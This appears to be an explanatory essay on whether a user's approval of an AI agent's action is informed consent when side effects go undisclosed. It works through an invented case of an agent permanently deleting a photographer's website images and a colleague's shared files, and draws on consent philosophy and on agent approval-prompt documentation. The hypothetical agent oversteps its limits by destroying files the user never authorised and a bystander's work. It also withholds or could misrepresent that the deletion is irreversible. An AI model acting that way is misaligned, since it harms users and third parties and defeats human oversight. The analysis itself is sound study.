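# Whether approving an AI agent's action is informed consent when its side effects are undisclosed

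## What an approval prompt is and what informed consent requires

An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as deleting files, sending messages, running commands or placing orders. Many agents stop before a consequential step and wait for the user to approve or reject it. The message describing the proposed action or plan is an approval prompt. At least one large vendor treats the user's approval as consent. AWS's developer page *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends such prompts so that certain actions happen "only after explicit user consent". In most of the literature on consent in medicine, law and moral philosophy, consent requires that the person know what she is agreeing to. Approval prompts are short, and a single action can have a great many effects. The question is whether a user who approves an action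 has given informed consent to it when the prompt left out some of those effects.

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) document 30 prominent products and, instead of defining the term, look for four properties: the system works with little human oversight, pursues broad goals by breaking them into smaller ones, changes things in the world through its tools, and copes with vague instructions. Consent becomes relevant because an agent can change things. They note that an agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on its output. They also borrow a scale of autonomy based on the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Making the user an approver is a design choice and doesn't indicate how capable the software is. According to *Levels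 of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a paper on the website of Columbia's Knight First Amendment Institute, even a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

### How an approval works

A language model acts by producing a tool call, which is the name of a tool together with its inputs (a delete tool and a list of files, say), and ordinary software then runs the call. Approval comes between these two steps. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide for people who build agents with the company's software kit, describes the sequence. The developer marks a tool as needing approval, either always or under some condition written in code. When the model calls that tool, the software checks the rule. If the call needs approval and nobody has yet decided, the software pauses the whole run without executing the call and returns a list of pending requests. The developer's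 application shows these to the user, who approves or rejects each one, and the run resumes where it stopped.

So the developer decides which actions the user is told about. In one of the guide's examples, a tool for sending email asks for approval only if the subject line contains the word "spam"; it sends every other email without telling the user. The developer also decides how the request is worded. The guide's sample prompt shows the agent's name, the tool's name and the inputs, then asks "Do you approve?" Inputs describe little of what an action does. With the guide's example tool for cancelling an order, the user would see an order number but not any cancellation fee.

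Other prompts give more information. One in Anthropic's documentation for the programming agent Claude Code pairs a plain-language description, "Run the test suite", with the literal command, `npm test`. The user learns the purpose and the means, but not what the tests do once they start, and a test suite can overwrite files or contact other machines.

Approvals also differ in how much they permit. The plain "Yes" in the Claude Code prompt permits one command, once. OpenAI notes that when an agent operates a computer's screen, a single approval can cover a batch of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking.

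Approving a plan can cover many actions at once. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally makes no edits until the user accepts it. According to Anthropic, the user can accept the plan and review each edit, send the agent back to keep planning, or accept the plan and let the work proceed in "auto mode", where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Someone who picks auto mode has approved a plan written before the work began. If a step has an effect that the plan did not cover, the user may never see a prompt about it.

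A user can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. The same Claude Code prompt offers "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text, and the software applies that answer in later sessions on the project. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, documentation for another developers' kit, describes a reply of "trust", which approves the current call and stores the decision for the rest of the session; the tool in its example deletes files. Such classes can be wider than they look. Anthropic warns that a rule permitting `devbox run *`, a command that launches other commands, also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the current folder. As a partial safeguard, Claude Code offers the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, though this still doesn't tell the user what the commands will do.

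Some users see hardly any prompts. Anthropic now starts interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code in auto mode by default, with a notice the first time, and the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* reports that agents working in web browsers give users little chance to intervene midway. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes express consent, which a person gives by an explicit undertaking or a direct act such as raising a hand, from tacit consent, which a person gives by silence or inaction when the choice is clear and uncoerced. Pressing "approve" is express consent, while leaving a default alone is at best tacit consent. I would not want an agent to delete anyone's files on the basis of tacit consent.

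### Dana's photographs and their side effects

The running example is an invented case. Dana, a photographer, asks an agent to cut her storage bill. The agent searches her folders and displays this prompt: "Delete 1,200 duplicate photos (40 GB) from Old Shoots? Saves $8 a month." She approves. The prompt omits that 90 of the files appear on her website, that her colleague Omar would lose his files in the shared folder, and that the deletion skips the trash, so she cannot simply restore what is deleted.

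A side effect is a result of an action that the user did not ask for. Dana asked for a smaller bill. The gaps on her website, the permanence of the loss and the harm to Omar are side effects, and they are undisclosed because the prompt does not describe them. An effect can be undisclosed even if nobody knew about it. Manson (2013), in *Informed consent*, lists side effects among the things clinicians must tell patients about, along with a proposed treatment's nature, purposes and risks.

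Prompts omit side effects for different reasons, and medical ethics treats those reasons differently. One reason is that nobody knew about the side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that when doctors are ignorant of a side effect purely because research into it is at an early stage, the usual view is that patients can still give informed consent. That view may not extend to Dana's agent. If nobody had checked whether her website used the files, the side effect was unknown because nobody had looked, not because research was at an early stage.

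In other cases the agent knew about the effect and left it out. "Knew" need only mean that the information was in the text the model was working from, such as a tool description stating that deletion is permanent. Staufer and colleagues add a similar caution about words such as "choose" and "pursue", which they use as shorthand for computational processes. The developer may have simply wanted to be brief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts complete concealment of a bad prognosis as deceit when the doctor means to leave a false impression. It also counts it as deceit when a doctor explains things in obscure Latin merely to impress, foreseeing that the patient won't understand. A prompt that showed Dana the setting `skip_trash=true` without explaining it would be uncomfortably similar to the doctor's Latin explanation.

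The agent could also have denied the effect, for example by answering yes if Dana had asked whether she could get the photos back. Lying about relevant matters is the clearest breach of informed consent. With software it can be hard to tell a lie from a mistake, but the difference may matter little to Dana, since she decides based on a false belief either way.

The facts given so far fit any of these histories. In the first two, she had the same information when she pressed the button, so if her consent is valid in only one of them, something outside her mind must make the difference. One of the main disputes in the theory of consent is whether anything outside a person's mind can do that.

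### Permissive consent, valid consent and the five conditions

The consent at issue is permissive consent, which waives a right so that an act that would have wronged the person no longer does. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes it as consent that "releases people from duties". A University of Maryland description of a book on the subject by the philosopher Hallie Liberto gives the example of letting someone into one's home, where entering would otherwise be trespass. By default, people can waive only their own rights. Dana can release others from duties they owe her over her own photographs, but she cannot release them from duties they owe Omar unless he has given her that authority.

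Consent is valid when it succeeds in waiving the right, and a person can say yes without waiving it. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) describes a physician who fails to disclose that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form and undergoes the operation. His consent was invalid, and the physician wronged him by operating. (Criminal lawyers commonly use "consent" only for valid consent, and would say that he gave none.) By the same reasoning, the record of Dana's click proves that she said yes, but not that her consent was valid.

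Informed consent is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Bioethicists usually break this into five conditions, which Dougherty takes from the work of Tom Beauchamp:

- Capacity: the person is able to make a decision of this kind, as someone heavily intoxicated may not be.
- Disclosure: whoever seeks the consent tells her the relevant facts, in medicine the nature, purpose, risks and benefits of the treatment and the alternatives to it.
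- Understanding: she grasps what she is agreeing to, which is more than having had it in front of her.
- Voluntariness: she decides free of coercion, which most philosophers define roughly as a threat to make her seriously worse off unless she agrees.
- The act of consenting: she says yes, signs, nods or presses the button.

Philosophers disagree about how much disclosure and understanding informed consent requires. A patient who is herself a specialist may understand a treatment that nobody has explained to her, while another patient may be told every risk and understand none of them. Dougherty describes three positions. Some philosophers require only understanding, whatever its source. Others require both disclosure and understanding, because they regard consent as communication, which fails if the message is not understood. A third group requires full disclosure but accepts that the person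 may understand only a rudimentary description of the act, provided that the other party took reasonable steps to tell her the rest.

Dana has the rudimentary description, because she knows that the agent will delete photographs. But she was not told about the three side effects and does not understand them. Her approval falls short on all three positions if those effects are among the risks that a person in her place should be told about, though it may pass on all three if the effects are too minor. The disagreement among the philosophers would therefore matter more if the prompt had mentioned the trash and Dana had skimmed past it.

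It is fair to doubt how much of this applies to file storage, because the requirement of informed consent developed around surgery and research on human subjects, and its best-known defences appeal to the patient's health and her authority over her own body. Dougherty, however, intends his central claims to hold outside medicine. Medical rules also vary with the stakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that United States regulations waive the information requirement for some research that carries no more than minimal risk. It seems reasonable to keep the same conditions for consent to an agent's actions but to scale their demands to the stakes. Renaming a file doesn't call for a surgical consent form, but the permanent loss of a photographer's work is more than a minimal harm.

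Capacity and the act of consenting give no trouble in Dana's case, since she is a competent adult and she pressed the button. The rest of the question divides into five steps:

1. Establish what Dana agreed to, given that her one click has many true descriptions and the prompt supplied only one of them.
2. Sort what she did not know into foreground ignorance, which is not realising that she may be doing the very act in question, and background ignorance, which is knowing that she is doing it but not that she may be doing something further by it.
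3. Judge whether the missing facts mattered to her decision.
4. Decide who, if anyone, should have told her.
5. Check whether she could have understood the request and refused it, bearing in mind how often people approve such prompts.

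## Establish what the user agreed to

Clicking "approve" can do at least three things, and an undisclosed side effect raises a different problem in each case. The click can give permission, which waives a right that Dana holds, but the side effect may infringe a right that nobody waived. It can give the agent authority, so that what it does next counts as done in her name, but the agent may have exceeded that authority. Or it can be the last step in something Dana is doing herself, like pulling the lever of a machine, in which case the side effect is an accident she had while using a tool.

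### Permission, authority or the user's own act

Permissive consent releases somebody from a duty, and software has no duties. A delete tool, like a paper shredder, owes Dana no restraint, so if her click releases anyone, it must release a person or a company. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that an agent also has no legal personality in European law. When consent is defective, the business that obtained it is responsible first, and sometimes those who put the tool into circulation are responsible too.

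If Dana's approval is a form of permission, the party it most obviously releases is the company that runs the agent. The company would have wronged her if its software had entered her account and destroyed photographs without asking, and her permission would remove that complaint. It doesn't matter that she has never met anyone who works there. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, allow that one act of consent can waive rights against several parties, or against a collective whose members the consenting person doesn't know. Treating her approval as permission works less well if Dana runs free software on her own computer, because the people who published the code do nothing to her files, and it is hard to say whom she would be releasing.

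The second reading treats the agent as a representative. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent is an actor, not merely a tool, because it can perceive, plan, reason and call tools, and that the user delegates authority to it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the comparison is imperfect because legal agency requires someone to agree to act for the principal under her control, and software can't agree to anything. Authority can still matter because it determines what other people may hold Dana to. According to Rida, when an agent accepts an offer, the user is bound only if the agent had, or appeared to have, the authority to accept it. That rule suits an agent that buys train tickets better than one that deletes photographs, since deleting photographs doesn't involve an agreement with anyone else.

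On the third reading, Dana deleted the photographs herself. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which is about whether websites should let agents in, likens a user's chosen agent to her browser. She is still the one entitled to use the site, and the agent only changes how she uses it, as long as it stays within what she authorised and the limits that would bind her too. People don't need permission to delete their own files, so on this reading "consent" looks like the wrong word.

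In *Presupposition and Consent* (*Feminist Philosophy Quarterly*, 2020), Ichikawa argues that the word sounds wrong because talk of consenting to an action takes for granted that somebody else wanted it done. In his example, he asks his busy friend Alice to read a draft, and she does. It makes sense to ask whether Alice consented to reading it. Bob hears about the same draft and writes to ask for a copy. It is strange to ask whether Bob consented to reading it, and strange to answer either "yes" or "no". Ichikawa compares the sentence "China has stopped stockpiling metals". The sentence, its denial and the corresponding question all take for granted that China used to stockpile metals.

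Dana wanted a smaller bill. The agent proposed deleting files to achieve that, and it chose the files and the method. Ichikawa also holds that people accept offers and invitations rather than consenting to them, and the prompt does look like an offer of help with Dana's own project. But his treatment of tattoo parlours suggests a way to divide the case. He says a customer doesn't strictly consent to the tattoo she picked out for herself, and he admits that this is an awkward implication he has to accept. She does consent to the liability waiver that the parlour asks her to sign, and she may consent to some of the artist's particular choices. Dana likewise chose to save money, but the agent's selection of files and its decision to bypass the trash were more like the artist's choices, so it makes most sense to ask whether she consented to those.

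Ichikawa also discusses a rival account of the word "consent". Several writers, including the legal scholars Catharine MacKinnon and John Gardner, think that talk of consent presupposes a passive party to whom something is done. A company's software removing files from Dana's account easily fits that description. People can also give permission in cases where the word "consent" is awkward. In an example Ichikawa takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, someone who asks a friend to move her car has already permitted him to move it. So the puzzle about the word doesn't show that no right was at stake.

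The three readings are compatible. Dana's click probably goes some way toward releasing the company from a duty, making the command to the storage service hers, and making her a participant in whatever happens to Omar's files. People who use agents at work seem to distinguish between permitting an action and wanting it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted as well as whether the rules allow it. It recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. On any of the three readings, someone still has to work out how much the click covered.

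### What a person must understand

Any act has indefinitely many true descriptions. Millum and Bromwich give the example of a clinician drawing blood. One could describe this as doing something to someone's body, or give the speed and compass bearing of a steel cylinder as it reaches the skin. The description could also include the purpose, such as growing stem cells, or the risks, such as bruising and infection. Dana's click can likewise be described as pressing a button, cutting a bill, deleting 1,200 files or removing pictures from a website.

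The user didn't need to understand every description of the action she approved. Nobody ever does, so that requirement would make valid consent impossible. But she must have understood at least one. If Daria asks Ezra whether she may kiss him, and he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, his "yes" isn't consent of any kind.

Millum and Bromwich conclude that a person needs to understand exactly three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking her to consent to. The first two are usually easy to understand, but a badly designed screen can obscure them. A user might press Enter to clear what she takes for a progress notice, not knowing that she is giving consent, or close the window to refuse, not realising that this counts as approval. Dana knew that she was giving consent and how to refuse it.

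For the third, they go back to the purpose of consent, which is to redraw the boundary between two parties so that one may now do something that would have violated the other's rights. The two therefore need only share an understanding of where the new boundary runs. Suppose a doctor asks a patient, "May I draw your blood?" and both understand that this means putting a hypodermic needle into his arm and taking blood. His "yes" permits only that, and not another kind of needle, a needle somewhere else, a hug, or someone else taking the blood. Now suppose the patient believes that the doctor is an amateur artist who wants to sketch his bodily fluids. His "yes" permits nothing, because they don't share an understanding of the acts that would wrong him if she did them without permission.

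Their harder case is called Big Needle. Dr. Al-Bishi wants to take a muscle sample from Vincent's arm. The consent form describes the needle accurately, and she offers to show him the equipment, but he doesn't look. She asks, "May I insert a needle into your arm?" He pictures the small needle used for blood tests and agrees. The biopsy needle, a gun needle, is much bigger, and he would have refused if he had known.

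Consent doesn't require two people to picture the same thing, but they must share more than the dictionary meaning of the words. If Freya texts that she is waiting outside in her car, and Massimo imagines a red Corvette but finds a white Mini, she has still told him where she is. The word "needle", however, also covers gramophone needles, and Vincent hasn't agreed to one of those.

Millum and Bromwich instead use the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a speaker is being cooperative, which includes saying enough and staying relevant, so they take her to mean more than her words literally state. In a clinic, for example, "needle" conveys "medical needle". Following the philosopher Jennifer Saul, Millum and Bromwich distinguish what a speaker is trying to convey in this way from what the hearer takes her to convey. Only the overlap between the two is successfully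 communicated, and only that overlap sets the limits of the consent. Vincent's case therefore has three possible outcomes, and the trash question in Dana's case has the same structure.

| Meanings | Vincent | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| The hearer's meaning is broader and includes the speaker's | He understood "medical needle" and the doctor meant the gun needle. He consented to the gun needle. | She understood "remove by any method" and the company meant permanent removal. She consented to permanent removal. |
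| The speaker's meaning is broader and includes the hearer's | He understood "hypodermic needle" and the doctor meant any medical needle. He consented to a hypodermic only. | She understood "move to the trash" and the company meant any method. She consented to the trash only. |
| The meanings don't overlap | He understood "hypodermic needle" and the doctor meant the gun needle. He consented to nothing. | She understood "move to the trash" and the company meant permanent removal. She consented to no deletion at all. |

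Millum and Bromwich argue that people often consent to things that turn out differently from what they imagined, and that a surprise doesn't undo the consent if what happens falls within what the person understood. This is their reply to the objection that the first row seems harsh on Vincent.

This account is hard to apply to software because it needs a speaker. We can ask what a developer meant by "delete" in a fixed prompt, but when a language model composes the sentence, perhaps nobody meant anything in particular by it. Millum and Bromwich say they could rebuild their argument on a different theory of communication, such as one based on the parties' shared assumptions. But they also insist that the limits of consent depend on what the two parties actually conveyed and understood, not on what they should have. If nobody meant anything in particular by the prompt, it is unclear what the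 user's understanding is supposed to overlap with.

They also require less understanding than most writers on medical consent do. They accept that a patient's consent is invalid if the doctor withholds a known risk despite having reason to think the patient would care about it. But they think it is invalid because the doctor exercises illegitimate control over the patient's decision by withholding the risk, not because the patient lacks understanding. If they are right, Dana's consent could cover the deletion and still be invalid because someone chose to withhold information.

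Consent can be invalid even when nobody has behaved badly. Millum and Bromwich discuss a woman who mishears a request for her lawn blower as a request for her lawn mower and says yes. The borrower who takes the blower has done nothing wrong. They argue that validity still matters when what happened can be reversed. If he had been asking to keep the blower, she would have grounds to ask for it back. The company might be in the borrower's position with respect to Dana, but it has nothing to return if the deletion skips the trash.

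### Valid consent to something else

Tilton and Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, think writers should ask what a person agreed to. Most writers instead ask whether the agreement was good enough to count. Someone who consents to one way of doing a thing hasn't consented to every way of doing it. Suppose visitors ask to come in and inspect the windows, and the owner says yes. If they come back in the middle of the night and walk in without knocking, they enter without consent, even though the owner validly consented to their entering.

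Most of Tilton and Ichikawa's cases concern sex. In one, Evelyn agrees to sex with Bryson using a condom, and he secretly removes it. Tilton and Ichikawa say her consent was valid but didn't cover sex without a condom, whereas a common diagnosis is that his lie about being willing to use one made her consent invalid. They defend their view by varying the story. If Bryson had lied but then changed his mind and used the condom, he would not have violated her sexual rights, so she must have validly consented to something. If he had been sincere when she agreed and decided to remove the condom only later, the violation would be just as bad.

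That last variation matters for software, where it may be impossible to show that anybody meant to mislead. On this view, Dana has a complaint if the deletion that took place wasn't the one she agreed to, whatever anyone knew or intended. But if the agent had moved only unneeded copies to the trash, she could hardly have said that it acted without her consent. Millum and Bromwich would agree in many cases, but in the third row of their table the click permits nothing, while Tilton and Ichikawa would normally find a narrower act that it did permit.

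Convention largely determines what someone has consented to when nobody spells it out, they say. At the end of a first date, Ravi asks Laura whether he may kiss her, without saying where, and she says that she would like that. By the conventions of their community, he may kiss her on the lips and put his hands on her face, but he may not touch her breasts. Earlier remarks can narrow a later "yes". If Evelyn has said that she always uses condoms, then an unqualified yes that evening means yes with a condom. A Canadian appeal court reasoned in much the same way in 2020 when it overturned an acquittal on similar alleged facts. An instruction that Dana gave an hour earlier, such as "don't lose anything I might want back", would likewise limit what her click approved, even if the prompt never repeated it.

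Convention also helps when no person chose the words in a prompt. The words still have a conventional meaning, so one can ask what "delete" ordinarily means in such a prompt without looking for an intention behind it.

The drawback is that conventions can be unsettled or unjust. Tilton and Ichikawa consider communities in which an unqualified yes to sex means yes to a partner who isn't transgender. Trans people there would have to disclose something that may put them in danger. Tilton and Ichikawa accept that such a convention, where it exists, sets the default content of consent, and they say the remedy is to change the convention. They also accept that where a convention is indeterminate, it may be indeterminate whether a person consented. This is a serious weakness for software, because the companies that write the prompts also do much to shape users' habits. If enough of them used "approve"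 to mean "approve whatever the tool does", users' consent could become broader without any user deciding that it should. Users have some protection because, as Tilton and Ichikawa point out, people can be wrong about what the conventions are, so a company can't settle what its users' clicks mean just by stating it in a manual.

### Fraud about the act and fraud about the inducement

Lawyers have long made a related distinction between fraud in the factum, which is deception about what someone is doing, and fraud in the inducement, which is deception about her reasons for doing it. Someone who signs a contract believing it to be a Christmas card is a victim of the first, and someone who signs because of a lie that the bank will otherwise take her house is a victim of the second. Dougherty's *Deception and Consent* reports that in Anglo-American law on sexual consent, fraud about the act typically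 makes the sex non-consensual. The law interprets that category narrowly, to include cases such as impersonation, and treats other deceptions as leaving the consent intact.

Parts of this apply easily to approval prompts. If Dana's button had been labeled "Compress" and the software had deleted the photos, she would have been wrong about the act. If the prompt had listed a saving of $8 when her plan charged a flat fee, she would have been wrong only about a reason to approve it. It is much less clear which kind of mistake she made about the website and the trash.

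Dougherty reports two main criticisms of the distinction. One is that nobody has a principled way to decide what belongs in the description of an act. If a man pretends to be single, the act could be described as sex or as sex with a married man. Dana's act could likewise be described as deleting photos or as deleting photos that her website was using. The other criticism is that the distinction seems tailored to sex, because fraud in the inducement typically voids an exchange of property. Dana's files are property, so her permission may not be valid even if the missing facts bear only on her reasons.

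That second criticism helps Dana only if someone deceived her. Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which includes misleading omissions but not omissions that let an existing false belief persist. If Dana already assumed that deleted files go to the trash, a prompt that left that assumption uncorrected might not be fraud of either kind.

Tilton and Ichikawa keep the distinction but change its basis. They define an act's core features as those that are part of what the person agreed to, so they don't need a theory of what sex or deletion essentially is. They also concede that fraud in the inducement may sometimes invalidate consent, and give the example of a surgeon who falsely tells a patient that an invasive operation is necessary.

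The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd argued that the limits of a person's consent depend on the description under which they intend an act. In a 1996 passage quoted by Dougherty, Alice sleeps with a man she mistakes for the film star Robert Redford. She consented if she intended to sleep with "that man", whoever he was, but not if she intended to sleep with the star. Hurd thinks that most intentions are of the second kind.

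She explains this by distinguishing de re intentions, which are about a particular thing however the person thinks of it, from de dicto intentions, which depend on how the person thinks of it. Dougherty points out that "that man, whoever he is" is itself a way of thinking about the man, so both of Hurd's intentions are de dicto. A genuine de re report would say that Alice intends, of the impostor, to sleep with him, which is true no matter whom she takes him for. So intending something of the actual person isn't enough for valid consent. Having some description in mind that fits him isn't enough either, because "the man in front of me" always fits.

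The correction weakens one defence of Dana's agent, that she approved the deletion of those very files. She did approve it, and she may have been thinking of them as "the files on this list". But she was probably also thinking of them as spare copies, and 90 of them were not.

Hurd's approach leaves open which of several descriptions in a person's mind the act has to fit. One strict answer is that the act must have no deal-breaker, a feature that would lead her to refuse. Another answer, which Dougherty takes from Hallie Liberto, is based on people's rights. We have a right that others not have sex with us, which we can waive for any reason, but no separate right against sex with someone who has a headache. So a partner's undisclosed headache doesn't invalidate consent. This test is helpful for side effects because it distinguishes omitted effects that involve a separate right from those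 that only make the permitted act less attractive.

Hurd holds that consent is a state of mind, while Millum and Bromwich hold that it must also be communicated. In their example, a friend asks to borrow your car, and you say you'll think about it. He correctly predicts that you will agree, so he takes it, and you are rightly outraged. By the same reasoning, an agent would not have Dana's approval just because it had predicted it perfectly. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, mentions agents that learn what a user wants and ask only when they depart from the expected path. If consent must be communicated, the user has to agree to that arrangement before such an agent can rely on its predictions.

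### What Dana's click covered

The prompt read, "Delete 1,200 duplicate photos (40 GB) from Old Shoots? Saves $8 a month." All 1,200 photos may be duplicates in the narrow sense that each has the same contents as another file. A cooperative speaker who offers to remove duplicates from a folder called Old Shoots to save a few dollars also gives the impression that nobody will miss them. But a web page can display one of those copies even if an identical file exists elsewhere.

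If Dana understood "spare copies" and the software's criterion was "identical files", her click covered only files that were both. That excludes the 90 on the website, which weren't spare. If the website is the only issue, her click covered the other 1,110.

One could reasonably object that the agent did only one thing, deleting identical files, and that the gaps on the website were a consequence. Millum and Bromwich don't require a person to understand an act's consequences to consent to it. On that view, Dana would be like Vincent in the first row of the table, because she permitted the deletion of duplicates and some turned out to matter. Her complaint would then be about disclosure.

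Liberto's test favours Dana. To take 90 pictures down from her website directly, the company's software would plainly have needed her permission, separately from any permission to tidy a storage folder. It should still need that permission when it removes them by way of the folder. Convention seems to support the same conclusion, since a human assistant told to clear out old duplicates would not suppose that Dana had authorised changes to her public portfolio. The better view is therefore that her consent did not extend to the 90 files, although the argument from consequences isn't foolish.

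It is harder to tell whether Dana took "delete" to mean moving the files to the trash or removing them for good. Desktop file managers generally move deleted files to a trash folder, while typed commands such as `rm` generally remove them at once. Dana was reading a question in plain English, so the trash is the more natural interpretation. But she also wanted to pay for less storage, and some services keep charging for files in the trash. A user who knew this might take "delete", next to a promised saving, to mean "delete for good". Even that user would probably expect a chance to change her mind before the files disappeared.

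Permission to move a file also seems different from permission to destroy it, much as lending a lawn blower differs from giving it away. That supports reading the click as permission for a recoverable deletion only. Still, the convention is not fully settled, and on Tilton and Ichikawa's account it may be indeterminate whether Dana consented to the permanent loss. Adding "cannot be undone" to the prompt would have removed this ambiguity.

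Longer tasks make it even harder to establish what the user agreed to. Jenkins and colleagues say that existing consent mechanisms treat consent as a single event, but an agent's work may involve many steps, with retries and fallbacks. In their example, an agent shares the user's address with one restaurant's booking service, fails to get a table and tries another restaurant. The user agreed to a booking, but the first service now has the address without having provided one. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that boundaries stay in place when an agent changes its plan. Applied to consent, this means that approving a plan shouldn't count as approving whatever the agent tries when the plan fails.

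### Omar's files and other people's rights

Dana's approval did not change Omar's rights, however broad it was. On Millum and Bromwich's account, this is because consent changes the parties' rights and duties only with respect to one another. Omar would still have his complaint if the prompt had prominently mentioned his files and Dana had read every word, because telling Dana more can improve her consent but can't supply Omar's.

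Calling the agent Dana's tool or representative doesn't give her any more authority over Omar's photographs. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that account holders should have a right to act through automated agents, but only for actions that the user has authorised and that her existing account privileges allow. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* similarly holds the agent to limits that would constrain the user. If Dana would wrong Omar by deleting his photographs herself, having software delete them doesn't make the deletion innocent.

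However, account privileges are not quite the same as moral rights. The storage service may well let any member of a shared folder delete anything in it. The deletion is then within Dana's privileges, but Omar has still lost his work. An agent that checks only whether the account can perform an action will miss this. The case would be different if Omar had told Dana that she could clear out the folder whenever she liked. He would have given her authority over his files, and we would have to establish what he had agreed to, using the same methods as for the first agreement.

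Shi and DiFranzo (2026) treat such bystanders as a common case in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They observe that an agent may alter a colleague's code, edit a shared record or cancel another passenger's travel. The operator can have a complete technical record of the action while the affected person has no notice of it and no way to get it corrected. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, for mechanisms that make an agent's actions accountable. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 documents, a way to recover from a wrong action in two, and a way for someone to contest an action in only one. They chose documents that were rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative, and a mechanism may exist without appearing in public. Even so, the contrast suggests that developers describe what their agents can do far more fully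 than the remedies available to a person in Omar's position.

Shi and DiFranzo want checkpoints before actions that affect people beyond the user, as well as before actions that are hard to reverse. Such a checkpoint would help Omar only if it led somebody to ask him or led Dana to leave his files alone. Jenkins and colleagues say that agents acting for several parties will need group consent and ways of negotiating it. They leave open whose consent should govern for bystanders who never dealt with the agent. Omar's case is easier than most of those because Dana knows who he is and could have messaged him.

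## Sort what the user did not know into foreground and background

Dana knew that the agent would delete photographs, but she didn't know that it would skip the trash or how the deletion would affect her website and Omar. Her case differs from that of a person who doesn't realise she is deleting anything. The difference affects whether the person acted intentionally, and some philosophers think it also affects whether she acted voluntarily.

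### Aristotle and Hyman on acts done through ignorance

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts an act as involuntary when someone does it under compulsion or from ignorance. He means ignorance of particulars, which are the circumstances of the act and the things it affects. A person may not know what he is doing, whom or what he is acting on, what instrument he is using, what his act will lead to, or how he is doing it. Aristotle's examples include a man who fired a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, and someone who gave a sick man a drink to save him and killed him with it. He does not excuse ignorance of right and wrong. He would have blamed Dana if she had known that some of the files were Omar's but thought she was entitled to destroy a colleague's work.

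All three things Dana did not know fit Aristotle's list. The website and Omar's files concern what she was acting on, and the trash concerns how she was doing it. But Aristotle calls an act done owing to ignorance involuntary only if the person regrets it afterwards. Without regret, he calls it "not voluntary", a separate category. So Dana's act was involuntary if the gaps on her website horrified her, but "not voluntary" if she did not mind them because she was about to close the site anyway. This is awkward for a theory of consent, since a company needs to know whether it has permission before it deletes anything.

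Aristotle also distinguishes acting because of ignorance from acting in ignorance. A drunk man may not know what he is doing, but he acts because he is drunk. A user who clicks through her twentieth prompt of the morning without reading it is a little like him, because haste explains her click better than anything missing from the prompt. Dana's case is different because she could not have learned about the trash from her prompt, however carefully she read it.

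In his 2015 book *Action, Knowledge, and Will*, the philosopher John Hyman says an act is voluntary "if it is due to choice as opposed to ignorance or compulsion" (quoted in a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend recent work). Buckareff's (2016) review, which has the same title as the book, explains that Hyman treats voluntariness as an ethical concept and intention as a psychological one. Hyman thinks philosophers have confused the two, and that an act can be intentional without being voluntary.

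Hyman defines the voluntary in terms of ignorance, not knowledge, and a person can fail to know something without acting out of ignorance of it. Suppose a driver believes, on the word of an untrustworthy source, that he is going against the traffic on a one-way street. He doesn't know it, yet he can't excuse himself by saying that he drove that way out of ignorance. Similarly, if Dana had read on an unreliable forum that the agent's deletions were permanent, and had believed it, she could hardly say later that she approved the deletion out of ignorance.

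Aristotle and Hyman disagree about whether acts done under threat are voluntary. When sailors throw their cargo overboard in a storm, or a man does something base on a tyrant's orders to save his family, Aristotle calls the act mixed but "more like voluntary actions", because the person moves his own limbs and chooses the act at the time. Hyman holds that someone who gives in to a sufficiently grave threat acts knowingly and intentionally but not voluntarily.

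### Three senses of "voluntary"

Hyman takes no position on whether ignorance, like a threat, can leave an act intentional but not voluntary. Carbonell Palasí (2022), in *Intentional Is Not Voluntary*, argues that it can, and introduces the terms "foreground" and "background" ignorance to explain when. This is a master's thesis in analytic philosophy from the University of Barcelona, about 8,000 words long, and it lacks the standing of a peer-reviewed article. In the abstract of a later conference talk, *Ignorance in Voluntary and Intentional Actions*, Carbonell (2024) presents the position as unusual, saying that most philosophers' work suggests ignorance affects voluntary and intentional action in the same way.

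The thesis separates three senses of "voluntary". In the first, the act is one the person can control, unlike a reflex or sleepwalking. In the second, she does it without reluctance, unlike a student who reads Hegel unwillingly. In the third, she has not been coerced or manipulated into it, unlike someone who hands over her wallet because of a threat.

Dana's click was voluntary in the first two senses, since her finger didn't slip and she was happy to save $8 a month. Any doubt about whether she acted voluntarily must therefore concern manipulation. Carbonell Palasí has this sense in mind when he says that ignorance can make an intentional act non-voluntary. It is also a moral sense, and applying it requires knowing what other people did to the person as well as her state of mind.

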